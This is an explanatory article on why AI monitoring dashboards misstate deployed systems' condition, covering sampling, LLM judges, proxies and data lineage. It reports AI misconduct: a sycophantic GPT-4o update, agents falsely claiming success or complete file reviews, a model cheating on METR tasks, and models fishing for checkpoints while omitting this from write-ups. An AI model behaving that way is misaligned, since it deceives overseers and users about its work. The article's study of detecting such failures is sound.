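# When AI monitoring dashboards misstate the condition of deployed systems

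## How a dashboard turns a running AI system into a status

A monitoring dashboard is a screen that summarises the condition of a running system for the people responsible for it. Nobody can read everything a deployed AI system does, so engineers reduce its activity to a few numbers, coloured tiles, charts and warnings. Each of these is an indicator, meaning any number, colour, lamp or message presented as the condition of a system.

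Almost everything on an AI dashboard is a derived indicator, meaning that software computes it from other data, which other software has usually computed in turn. The standard for judging such an indicator is the ground truth, which is what the system did, or the condition it was in, as the best available direct check would establish it. A reported failure rate of 1% misstates the system's condition if a careful reading of every conversation would have found 4%. This can happen even when every program between the system and the screen works as intended.

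### What counts as monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, of a system that is at least partly in working operation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The definition covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider matters such as economic trends. It includes both a person who reads 200 conversations on a Friday and a program that redraws a chart every minute.

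Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. Two small workshops included 33 specialists from federal agencies and 26 outside experts, and a larger one had 157 attendees. They put the total at over 250, though these figures add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the attendees' remarks come from notes and are anonymous. The work is therefore more useful for identifying what troubles practitioners than for estimating how common each problem is. One attendee called the measuring and recording of monitoring uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". One comment cannot show how widespread this neglect is, but readers can check for it in any dashboard they use by looking for some indication of how far off each number might be.

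Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from the workshops and papers, each with a guiding question. The examples in the right-hand column illustrate the categories for an agent that answers customers' questions.

| Category | Guiding question | Possible indicator for a support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of conversations that end in a wrong or missing answer |
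| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Seconds until the first reply |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Customers' ratings after a conversation |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another customer's data |
| Compliance | Does the system keep to the relevant rules? | Share of conversations with a legally required notice |
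| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Differences in outcome between groups of customers over years |

The categories overlap, as their creators admit, but they help prevent a common mistake. A system can be in excellent condition in one category and poor condition in another, and readers can't tell from a single "status" colour which category it describes.

### Why AI systems are harder to watch than ordinary software

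Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent whether they can return opened headphones after 40 days. The agent, a language model with access to the shop's order system, says yes, although the shop's policy allows returns only within 30 days.

Ordinary software monitoring would find nothing wrong here, because it tracks measures such as response time, availability and error rate. The reply about the headphones arrived promptly, in good English, and with no error code. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, explains that an AI system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality declines. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) says that such systems "fail silently", by making wrong decisions instead of crashing. A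 silent failure can begin in the services an agent calls, which may return the same success code for a search that found nothing and a search they did not understand (Li and Guo, *SilentProbe*, 2026). A model can even turn an error page into a fluent false report, as happened in an incident that *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents.

An AI agent may also produce different results when given the same task twice. An engineer following up the customer's complaint may ask the agent the headphones question again, get the right answer, and close the case. One successful rerun under identical conditions is decent evidence that a fault in a conventional program is gone, but a language model's reply is only one of many it could have given. Someone therefore has to estimate how often the model gets the answer wrong over many conversations.

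The rate itself changes because of drift, which is a shift over time in the data a system receives or in how its inputs relate to the right outputs. A new model of headphones brings questions that the agent has never received. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days, an answer that used to be wrong becomes right, although neither the question nor the agent has changed.

It can also be hard to know whether an agent's answer is right. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe this problem at Meta, where agents answer on behalf of many merchants. A promise of delivery in three days can be correct for one merchant and false for another, so no general answer key exists. Some failures are visible only across several replies, as when an agent asks again for an order number that the customer has already given.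 Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that developers of insurance agents get feedback only from later consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Coding agents are easier to check because a compiler and a set of tests can verify much of their work within minutes.

When teams cannot check whether a system's answers are right, they measure a proxy, a quantity that usually moves with the one that matters. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes support agents at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. Nubank tracks customer satisfaction and the share of requests that customers settle without human staff, and the paper points out that these two measures trade off against each other. A team can raise satisfaction without improving the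 agent's answers by handing hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff and leaving the easy cases to the agent.

The other option is to have a person or a model read the conversations. In 2025, developers of 31 deployed systems told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate those systems. Of the 31, 74% relied on human checking and 52% on a model as judge. In the researchers' separate interviews, every team that used a model as judge also had people review some of the output. The sample is small and leans towards the researchers' professional networks, but it suggests that the retailer's arrangement is ordinary.

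### One conversation on its way to the screen

In this invented example, the retailer's agent handles 100,000 conversations a day, and the one about the headphones must go through many steps before it can affect anything on a manager's screen.

Information is first lost when the system acts. The customer posts the headphones back, the shop refuses them, and the customer buys elsewhere from then on. The retailer's computers may never record any of this as information about the agent.

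Software meanwhile writes a log, a time-stamped record of what the agent did, but the log can omit the content of the conversation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the open standard OpenTelemetry, advises against capturing instructions, users' messages and model outputs by default because they are sensitive and often large, though developers can opt in. A retailer that kept the default would know which operation ran and which model the agent called, but would have no record of the sentence about the headphones. The entry would not look suspicious either, since the conventions require an error type only when the operation ends in an error. Fuller logs also have gaps. Nubank, for example, masks sensitive fields and limits how long it keeps the records.

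Grading conversations costs money, so a program draws a random sample, in this case 2,000 of the day's 100,000. Coverage, the share of a system's activity that the monitoring observes, is 2% here, so the headphones conversation has a one in fifty chance of being selected for grading. A random sample can represent the other 98,000 conversations as a group, but none of those is graded. A fault that affects three customers a day will be absent from the sample on about 94 days in 100.

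Commercial products work the same way. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026), an announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a service that samples and scores live traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's work. Customers can set rules that score only a percentage of sessions, and the scores appear on a dashboard with alarms. Microsoft also evaluates the quality of live traffic "at a sampled rate" and describes the accompanying dashboard as a source of real-time insights. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a reader who sees only the second may think the dashboard covers more of the traffic than it does.

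Each sampled conversation then gets a label, failed or sound. A fixed rule could assign the label, for instance by flagging every conversation in which the customer asks for a human, but the retailer uses an automated judge, a model that grades another AI system's outputs in place of a human reviewer. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound conversations that it leaves unflagged. If either is below 100%, some labels will contradict the ground truth, and a judge without access to the returns policy is unlikely to catch the wrong answer about the headphones. Luo and Gao report that auditors first checked one panel of judges on live traffic after it had been in production for over a year, and found that it detected one major class of failure no better than chance.

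People at the retailer review 200 conversations a week as a check. Their labels are often better evidence than the judge's, but they can also be wrong. At Meta, experts had to revise some of the human labels used as the reference.

Another program counts the labels and divides by the number of conversations. Twenty flagged conversations out of 2,000 make 1.0%, but the percentage doesn't show which twenty they were. Engineers use the word "slice" for a part of the traffic, such as one region, language or software version. If all twenty came from a slice of 100 conversations in Portuguese, the judge would have flagged one Portuguese conversation in five and none in any other language, and the total would still be 1.0%. The figure also depends on the rules for counting. In the system that Luo and Gao describe, a set of logical rules combines the verdicts of many narrow judges into one result.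 Changing a judge, or the order in which the rules apply, can alter the reported figure for the same conversations.

The result goes into a database, often through several tables that different teams maintain. Along the way, the number tends to get separated from its lineage (also called provenance), the record of which data and processing steps produced it. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. In one, at an e-commerce company, a participant recalled a filter that had excluded a quarter of the data, and thought the team had taken a few months to notice. The same session also included an account of a table that missed its refresh after the team had built a second table on top of it.

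Next, the dashboard draws the tile. It rounds the number, picks a colour by comparing the number with a preset threshold, and prints the time of the last refresh. The tile usually omits the sample size, the margin of error and the distance to the threshold. Readers can also mistake the refresh time for the data age, which is the time since the events the value describes. A screen can refresh every minute and fetch the same day-old figure each time.

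Finally, a person looks at the tile, probably among dozens of others, and may notice only its colour. Alarms also take up that person's attention. When many alarms are false, repeated or unimportant, people respond to them less, which is called alarm fatigue.

Later steps cannot restore information lost in earlier ones. If the log omits a sentence, neither redesigning the dashboard tile nor taking a larger sample from the log will recover it.

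### A green tile

At ten in the morning, the retailer's manager opens the dashboard and sees a green tile that reads "Failures 1.0%, updated 1 minute ago". The agent handles 100,000 conversations a day, and the automated judge scores a random 2,000 of them. People review 200 conversations a week, or about one in 3,500. If the 1.0% held for all conversations, the agent would be failing 1,000 customers a day.

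The manager might conclude from the tile that about 1,000 customers a day get bad service, that the agent is working properly this morning, or only that a judge flagged 20 conversations at some point in the past. Which of these conclusions is justified depends first on what "Failures" means.

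## Establishing what each indicator measures

"Failures" on the retailer's tile could mean crashed conversations, complaints, wrong answers, or whatever a particular program counts. To find out, someone has to write two short entries for the tile and for every other indicator on the dashboard. The first entry names the event or reading that would change the indicator if it came out differently. The second describes a state in which the system is failing but the indicator still reads healthy.

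For the tile, the first entry might be "A judge model read 2,000 transcripts and marked 20 of them as failed." It doesn't mention customers because nothing that happens to a customer after the conversation can change the number. The second might be "The agent accepts returns after 40 days, and the judge passes these conversations because it has no copy of the returns policy." Whoever writes the second entry will want to know whether the judge has the policy, and can check.

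Identifying the failing state takes more thought than recording the observation. A team that cannot think of one has probably described the indicator's label instead of what it measures. The entry would be blank only if the indicator checked the outcome completely and without error, which is rare.

The likely errors depend on the kind of observation an indicator uses. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether customers receive the refunds the agent promises. A tile labelled "Refunds completed" could be based on any of the observations in this table.

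| Kind of indicator | Observation that sets it | Failing state in which it still reads healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The agent sent a refund request to the payment service | The payment service rejected the request |
| Component's own report | The payment service replied "success" | The service put the request in a queue, and the queue has stalled |
| Proxy | The customer did not write again within a week | The customer gave up |
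| Outcome | The bank's records show a payment to the customer | The payment arrived, but for the wrong amount |

A command indicator is useful because it is available at once, while the bank's records may take days. A tile labelled "Refunds requested" would be accurate. A label is misleading if it describes an outcome when the program has only counted commands.

Even when the outcome can be observed, someone has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long people need to do it. The model had cheated on some tasks. From the same model behaviour, METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and above 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks to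 give a reliable estimate.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of people taking a command as proof that it was carried out is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor's own cooling water heated up and expanded, which raised the pressure. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that helps to control that pressure, and let steam and water out through a drain pipe. Within seconds the reactor shut down automatically and the pressure began to fall. The valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

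When a control room lamp at Three Mile Island indicated that the electric power holding a valve open had gone off, the operators assumed the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the lamp showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent.

The plant had added this lamp after an incident a year earlier, in which the relief valve stuck open. Its designers knew about that failure but still based the lamp on an observation that could not reveal it. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers. An engineer who knew that record could have written in one line that the lamp fails when the signal goes out but the valve stays open.

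The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons (121,000 litres) of cooling water, over a third of its capacity. The operators shut a backup valve in the same line at 6:22, but accounts differ about why. The supplier's representative recalled asking by telephone whether the backup valve was closed. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

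During those two hours the operators had plenty of other evidence that the valve was open. The drain pipe beyond the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the pipe had been running hot for weeks because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening at the start. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the reactor building. Four minutes later a safety disc burst on the tank that collected the valve's discharge, and heat and pressure built up inside the building. A caller from a neighbouring building reported more than six feet of water in the sump, and the control room's computer showed the same figure. Soon after five o'clock, the main cooling pumps began to shake severely because they were pumping steam as well as water.

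The water level in the pressurizer kept rising, which seemed to contradict all this. The operators had learned to treat that level as a measure of how much water the whole system held, and in normal operation it was a good proxy. With the relief valve open, however, the pressure fell so far that water boiled inside the reactor, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, raising the level while the reactor was losing water. Fearing that the system would fill completely, the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

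According to the President's Commission, the plant would have escaped core damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency water running. The lamp was one of several causes. The Commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on warnings from earlier incidents. The control room made matters worse because more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and the printer that listed them fell over an hour behind. Still, the Commission found that the operators failed to heed other indications because they relied on the lamp. Once they believed that the valve was shut, they had to explain a hot pipe or a wet floor some other way, and they already had another explanation for a hot pipe.

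A crew at another plant had already worked out the same fault from indirect evidence. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Devanney's *A Little Background* recounts that 23 minutes into the incident, the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, learned that pressure was rising in the building around the reactor. Only a major leak could explain that, so he ordered the crew to close the backup valve. The comparison is limited because Davis-Besse was running at 9% of full power and its crew had more room for error. But Derivan's evidence did not depend on the valve's control circuit. This suggests a third entry for each indicator, an observation from a separate source that would look different in the failing state.

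### A quality gate that ignored quality scores

Software can have the same gap between a label and the observation behind it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent from their own company, Lumivate, that takes food and drink orders. In this study, it took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore whose customers write in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms it. To test it, a program called a scenario driver generated conversations, or rounds, on themes such as cancellations, large groups and dietary needs. Most rounds had five to nine customer messages.

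A judge model then gave each round a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate shipping gate issued the verdict that could block a release. In one batch of 100 rounds, the gate flagged none, but a human analyst who read the same conversations in full and the agent's calls to other software confirmed 23 distinct defects.

In one set of 220 rounds, the judge wrote bug notes on 125, but the gate passed all 220. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes concerned the cart or order confirmation. The judge's form had no category for either, and the judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart for dairy. The judge filed this kind of safety problem under brand voice too.

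A better form would not have changed the verdict, because the scores did not affect the gate. Zhang and colleagues examined the code and found that a round failed only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a hard assertion, a fixed rule that software can check without judgement. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate reported 121 failures, and in every one the agent had returned no response. In practice, the gate checked whether the agent had answered, and an entry saying so would have shown readers that a pass meant very little about the quality of the answer.

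The counts need caution. The scenario driver favoured complicated conversations, in which the gate does worst, the numbers are small, and the makers studied only their own system. The count of 23 defects depends on one analyst. Zhang and colleagues also report that the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in a batch numbered within the same hundred rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero. None of this affects the finding about the wiring, which comes from the code and the logged verdicts. A statistical correction for judge error would not have fixed the gate's figure, because there is nothing to adjust when the count is zero.

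Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories to the judge's form and connecting them, or the notes, to the gate. In their data, two people who independently labelled 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 rounds, so a gate that failed every round with a note would have blocked more than half of them. The samples may differ, and each person missed some defects that the other found, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many notes were false alarms. Someone should compare a sample of the notes with the ground truth before connecting them to the gate.

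### Users' approval as a proxy for quality

A team can measure a proxy accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests before launch mostly looked good. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the new version.

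The warnings came from expert testers, who talk with each new model before its release. Some reported that the GPT-4o update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, but the company's deployment checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and the testers' vague unease, and it launched the update because users had reacted positively.

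If the model flattered people and they enjoyed it, their ratings in the A/B test would go up because of the fault. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, so the test relied partly on the kind of feedback that training had just encouraged the model to seek. A favourable result was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

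OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored early use and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

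Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers find a model slightly off and no problem follows, so this one episode cannot show how much weight such impressions deserve in general. It does support the narrower rule that good metrics are not a reason to dismiss testers' concerns about something no metric measures.

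### Agents' reports of their own work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a message saying so. A dashboard that counts those messages as completed tasks relies on the agent's own report, which can be convincing even when it is wrong.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the databases the agents should have changed. One collection held 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight model families, and the task failed in 1,730 of them. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, or about one in ten of all conversations in each field. Advani classified the messages by word patterns, and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with the classification 91.5% of the time.

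In telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, the share was only 3% of failures. Advani sees this as a promising sign that independent checks reduce false claims, but telecoms was the only field with such checks, so other differences between it and the other fields could also explain the result.

The other collection came from AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so a dashboard built on that field would have shown every finished task as a success. Advani excluded those designs. In the other two, agents that had failed and recorded a status chose "success" 75.8% of the time. The models were from the GPT-4 period, so the percentage is a poor guide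 to current agents, but a status field that can take only one value would be equally uninformative with a newer model.

A second model that reads the conversation may not provide an independent check. Advani tested five judge models on the customer-service conversations, with several sets of instructions, and scored how well they separated false claims of success from true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident wording raised the judges' ratings whether or not the agent had done the work. These judges are no longer the newest models, but any judge that sees only what the agent wrote still can't see the database directly.

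Newer agents also overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files in a task fit together in each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. A program then searched the log of each run for text from every file. It counted a file as covered if the log contained even one line from it that appeared in no other file.

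Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs (59% to 96% depending on the model), the agent either claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. A model classified the reports and may have mislabeled some, but the count of unread files comes directly from the logs.

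Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. A dashboard could count the files in the log instead of relying on the agent's claim. That indicator would need its own failing state, because an agent can read only the first line of a file and miss a defect on the twentieth.

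A report can also mislead without containing a plainly false statement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processing time on graphics processors, the chips used to train models, to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted the ones Sol had done.

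The two write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or copied existing work. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but the researchers had to check every result themselves, work that a trustworthy report would have spared them.

For refunds, the retailer's payment records are a better source than the agent's messages. A program can match each conversation in which the agent promises a refund with those records, and list the promises still unpaid after the usual processing time. The tile can then show their number under the label "Promised refunds not paid", with the list available to the staff who have to pay the refunds.

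## Tracing a displayed number back to its sources

The first entry for the retailer's tile was "A judge model read 2,000 transcripts and marked 20 of them as failed." It leaves out parts of the number's lineage, such as which transcripts were read, which version of the judge read them and which program counted the results. Without these details, a manager who sees the tile jump to 3% can't tell whether the agent got worse or a colleague changed the judge.

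Database researchers developed most of the theory for business reports and scientific databases, before language models were in use. It applies well to AI monitoring dashboards because failure rates are also computed from rows in a table.

### From a total to the rows behind it

A data warehouse is a database that gathers data from several sources for analysis. In *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, Cui and Widom show how to find the exact source rows that produced an item in a warehouse. In their example, a user keeps a list of promising industries. An industry qualifies if at least one of its stocks trades above the average price paid for it and its price is low enough relative to its earnings. To find out why "computer" is on the list, the user runs a trace, which returns four rows about one company: its latest stock price, its earnings and two purchases of its shares. The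 trace leaves out a second computer company because its stock did not meet both conditions.

For a single step of a calculation, Cui and Widom define the lineage of a result as the largest set of input rows that produces exactly that result when the step runs on those rows alone, and in which every row contributes something to the result. When a calculation has several steps, the trace works backwards through them to the original tables.

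By this definition, the lineage of the tile's count of 20 is the twenty rows marked as failures, and the lineage of the 2,000 is the whole sample. Someone who reads the twenty flagged conversations might quickly discover that all of them were in Portuguese. They won't find the wrong answer about the headphones if the judge passed it, because that conversation is among the 1,980 unmarked ones.

A trace also works only if the source rows still exist. Cui and Widom point out that sources can be inaccessible, resource-intensive to query or out of sync with the warehouse, and compare several ways of storing extra tables to help with tracing. Copying all the source data into the warehouse avoids going back to the sources, but the copies take a lot of storage and need upkeep. For the retailer, storing the identifiers and verdicts of 2,000 conversations a day takes very little space, at 730,000 short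 rows a year. The transcripts take more space and contain personal data, so the retailer may have to delete them after a while. Tracing an old figure would then produce a list of conversation identifiers without the transcripts.

### Which inputs were enough

A plain list of contributing rows can include some that weren't necessary for the result. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced two more precise alternatives: why-provenance, the sets of inputs that would each be enough to justify a result, and where-provenance, the cell from which a query copied a value.

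*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates why-provenance and where-provenance with a travel website. A query lists the agencies that offer boat tours, with their phone numbers. One agency, BayTours, has a boat tour to Santa Cruz and another to Monterey. Its lineage contains three rows, one for the agency and one for each tour, but either tour alone would have put BayTours on the list. The why-provenance lists the two justifications separately, so a reader can see that BayTours would stay on the list if it cancelled one of the tours. The where-provenance of the phone number is a single cell in the table of agencies.

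Suppose the tile on the retailer's dashboard turns amber at 2%. That threshold is copied from a line in a settings file, and that line is its where-provenance. The 1.0% has no location it was copied from, because a program calculated it.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, also record how the inputs combine. They give each input row a letter and each result a formula made of those letters. Multiplying two letters means the result used both rows together, and adding means there was more than one way to reach it.

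Suppose the retailer's judge writes a separate row for each fault and finds two in the same conversation. Let c stand for the conversation's row, w for the "wrong answer" row and m for the "missing answer" row. A query that matches faults to conversations and lists every conversation with a fault gives this conversation the formula c·w + c·m. An engineer can then replace the letters with values to answer different questions.

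| Question | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the conversation on the list? | c, w and m are all "yes" | Yes |
| Would it stay there if a reviewer rejected the "wrong answer" verdict? | w becomes "no" | Yes |
| Would it stay there if the reviewer rejected both verdicts? | w and m become "no" | No |
| How many rows does the query produce for it before removing duplicates? | c, w and m are all 1 | 2 |

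For the yes-or-no questions, multiplication means "and" and addition means "or". The count uses ordinary arithmetic, so the tile could be wrong if the program counts rows instead of distinct conversations, because it would count this conversation twice. If all twenty flagged rows came in such pairs, only ten conversations would have a fault and the failure rate would be 0.5%.

A semiring is a set of values with addition and multiplication that obey most of the familiar rules, though subtraction may not be possible. Green and colleagues proved that, for queries that select, join and merge rows, one stored formula gives the right answer in any semiring where the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A team can therefore record the formula once and decide later which questions to answer with it.

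A failure rate also needs totals, and *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) extended the method to cover them. The tile's colour is harder to trace because it depends on comparing a total with a threshold. Previously, ProvSQL, a PostgreSQL extension that tracks lineage, could record such comparisons in its formulas but not evaluate them. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues solved this in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) by considering which combinations of input rows would satisfy the comparison. They also developed faster methods for some comparisons of counts, sums, minimums and maximums, because even twenty rows have more than a million combinations.

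### Standards for recording lineage

The number on a tile has usually passed through several programs from different suppliers, which need a common format for recording its history. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes such histories in terms of entities, activities and agents. Entities are things such as the conversation log, the sample, the verdicts and the figure of 1.0%. Activities, such as sampling, judging and counting, use entities and produce new ones. An agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, including both the judging software and the engineer who maintains it.

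PROV can also record the judge's prompt (the written instructions that the judge model receives) as a plan, its term for a set of intended steps. Because plans change, PROV treats each one as an entity with its own history.

W3C warns that a record showing that an activity used one thing and produced another does not prove that the first went into the second. A painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. Likewise, a judging program could open the retailer's returns policy and then cut it from the prompt to save space. The record would correctly list the policy as used, although it had no influence on the verdict.

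OpenLineage is a more practical standard, an open project for collecting lineage from data pipelines as they run. It describes datasets, the jobs that read and write them, and each run of a job. Teams can attach further information in blocks called facets, including ready-made ones for a job's source code, database query and owner, and for a dataset's version. In the programming example *Emit an OpenLineage Run Lifecycle*, the description of a run includes the one-hour period it covers and the text of its query. Large suppliers also support the format. For example, Google Cloud converts OpenLineage events into its own lineage records, as its *OpenLineage mapping* explains.

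Much of this lineage tracks only tables and jobs, which can produce false connections. By default, OpenLineage assumes that every input of a job feeds every output. In *Toward More Precise Lineage*, Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues give the example of a job that copies data from table A to table C and from table B to table D. Software reading the record may infer four connections when only two exist. If one nightly job at the retailer computed a failure rate from conversations and a sales total from orders, an engineer investigating the failure rate might waste an afternoon checking the orders table.

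Obuchowski and colleagues propose allowing each job's metadata to specify which inputs feed which outputs, down to individual columns where possible. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet*, already described in the documentation for version 1.53.0, does this. The facet helps only where the software that reports the job can identify the real connections and includes them.

### The lineage record of the green tile

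The retailer needs a record for each value the tile has displayed, because a single description of the tile would lose its history with each update. The record for this morning's 1.0% might contain the entries below. Every change in the right-hand column could move the figure even if the agent behaved the same way.

| Field | Entry | Change that could move the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Log source | Table of finished conversations, all regions | One region's logs stop arriving |
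| Sampling rule | 2,000 conversations a day, drawn at random | A filter removes very short conversations before the draw |
| Judge | Exact model version; prompt version 7; reads the transcript only | A new model or prompt |
| Thresholds | A judge score of 0.5 or more counts as failed; the tile turns amber at 2% | The score needed for a failure drops to 0.4 |
| Aggregation query | Version 12: distinct flagged conversations divided by distinct graded conversations | The query counts rows instead of conversations |
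| Time window | Conversations that began yesterday, midnight to midnight | The window becomes the last seven days |

OpenLineage's standard facets can hold the query, the dataset versions and the period, and a custom facet could hold the judge's details. If each step also passes on the times of the original conversations, the record can help establish how old the data is. The dashboard could open the record when someone clicks the tile.

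The judge field needs more than the model's name, because OpenAI's sycophantic update changed GPT-4o's behaviour without changing its name. The prompt needs its own version number because adding one sentence, such as "treat an incomplete answer as a failure", changes what the tile measures.

A new judge can change the displayed failure rate even when the agent's actual failure rate stays the same. Suppose 80 of the 2,000 conversations sampled on Monday contain a real failure, and so do 80 of the 2,000 sampled on Tuesday, a rate of 4% on both days. On Monday the old judge catches 16 of the 80 failures and wrongly flags 4 sound conversations, so the tile shows 20 flags out of 2,000, or 1.0%. Overnight an engineer installs a better judge. On Tuesday it catches 48 of the 80 failures and wrongly flags 12 sound conversations, so the tile shows 3.0% and turns amber.

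A new judge can also hide a real decline in quality. If the failures had doubled to 160 on Tuesday, and a laxer judge had flagged 16 of them and 4 sound conversations, the tile would have stayed green at 1.0%.

If every record includes the judge's version, the dashboard can break the line on the chart at the date the judge changed. The retailer can then run both judges on the same conversations for a few days. If the old judge flags 20 of 2,000 and the new one flags 60, the change adds two percentage points to the reported failure rate. That gap depends on how many real failures there are, so subtracting two points from every later figure would be a mistake. With 160 real failures instead of 80, and the same sensitivity and specificity, the old judge would report about 1.8% and the new one about 5.4%. If the retailer still has the older transcripts, it's safer to grade them again with the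 new judge and redraw the line.

Many teams already have the information they need to trace a displayed number but don't connect it to their charts. A participant from a financial technology company told Leest and colleagues that the team tracked configuration versions, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with sudden changes in the data. With little extra work, the program that draws the retailer's chart could compare each day's record with the previous one and mark any field that differs.

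### Lineage tools for models and agents

Recent research has extended lineage tracking to model training and the work of agents. The time and storage it requires vary widely. *ProvQML* (2026) tracks lineage through machine learning written as database queries. On the largest test of one training task, it took 272.80 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for a system that computed the model without lineage. The two systems are different programs, so lineage may not explain the whole difference. The lineage also takes up space for each pass of the training calculation, and the test made 100 passes.

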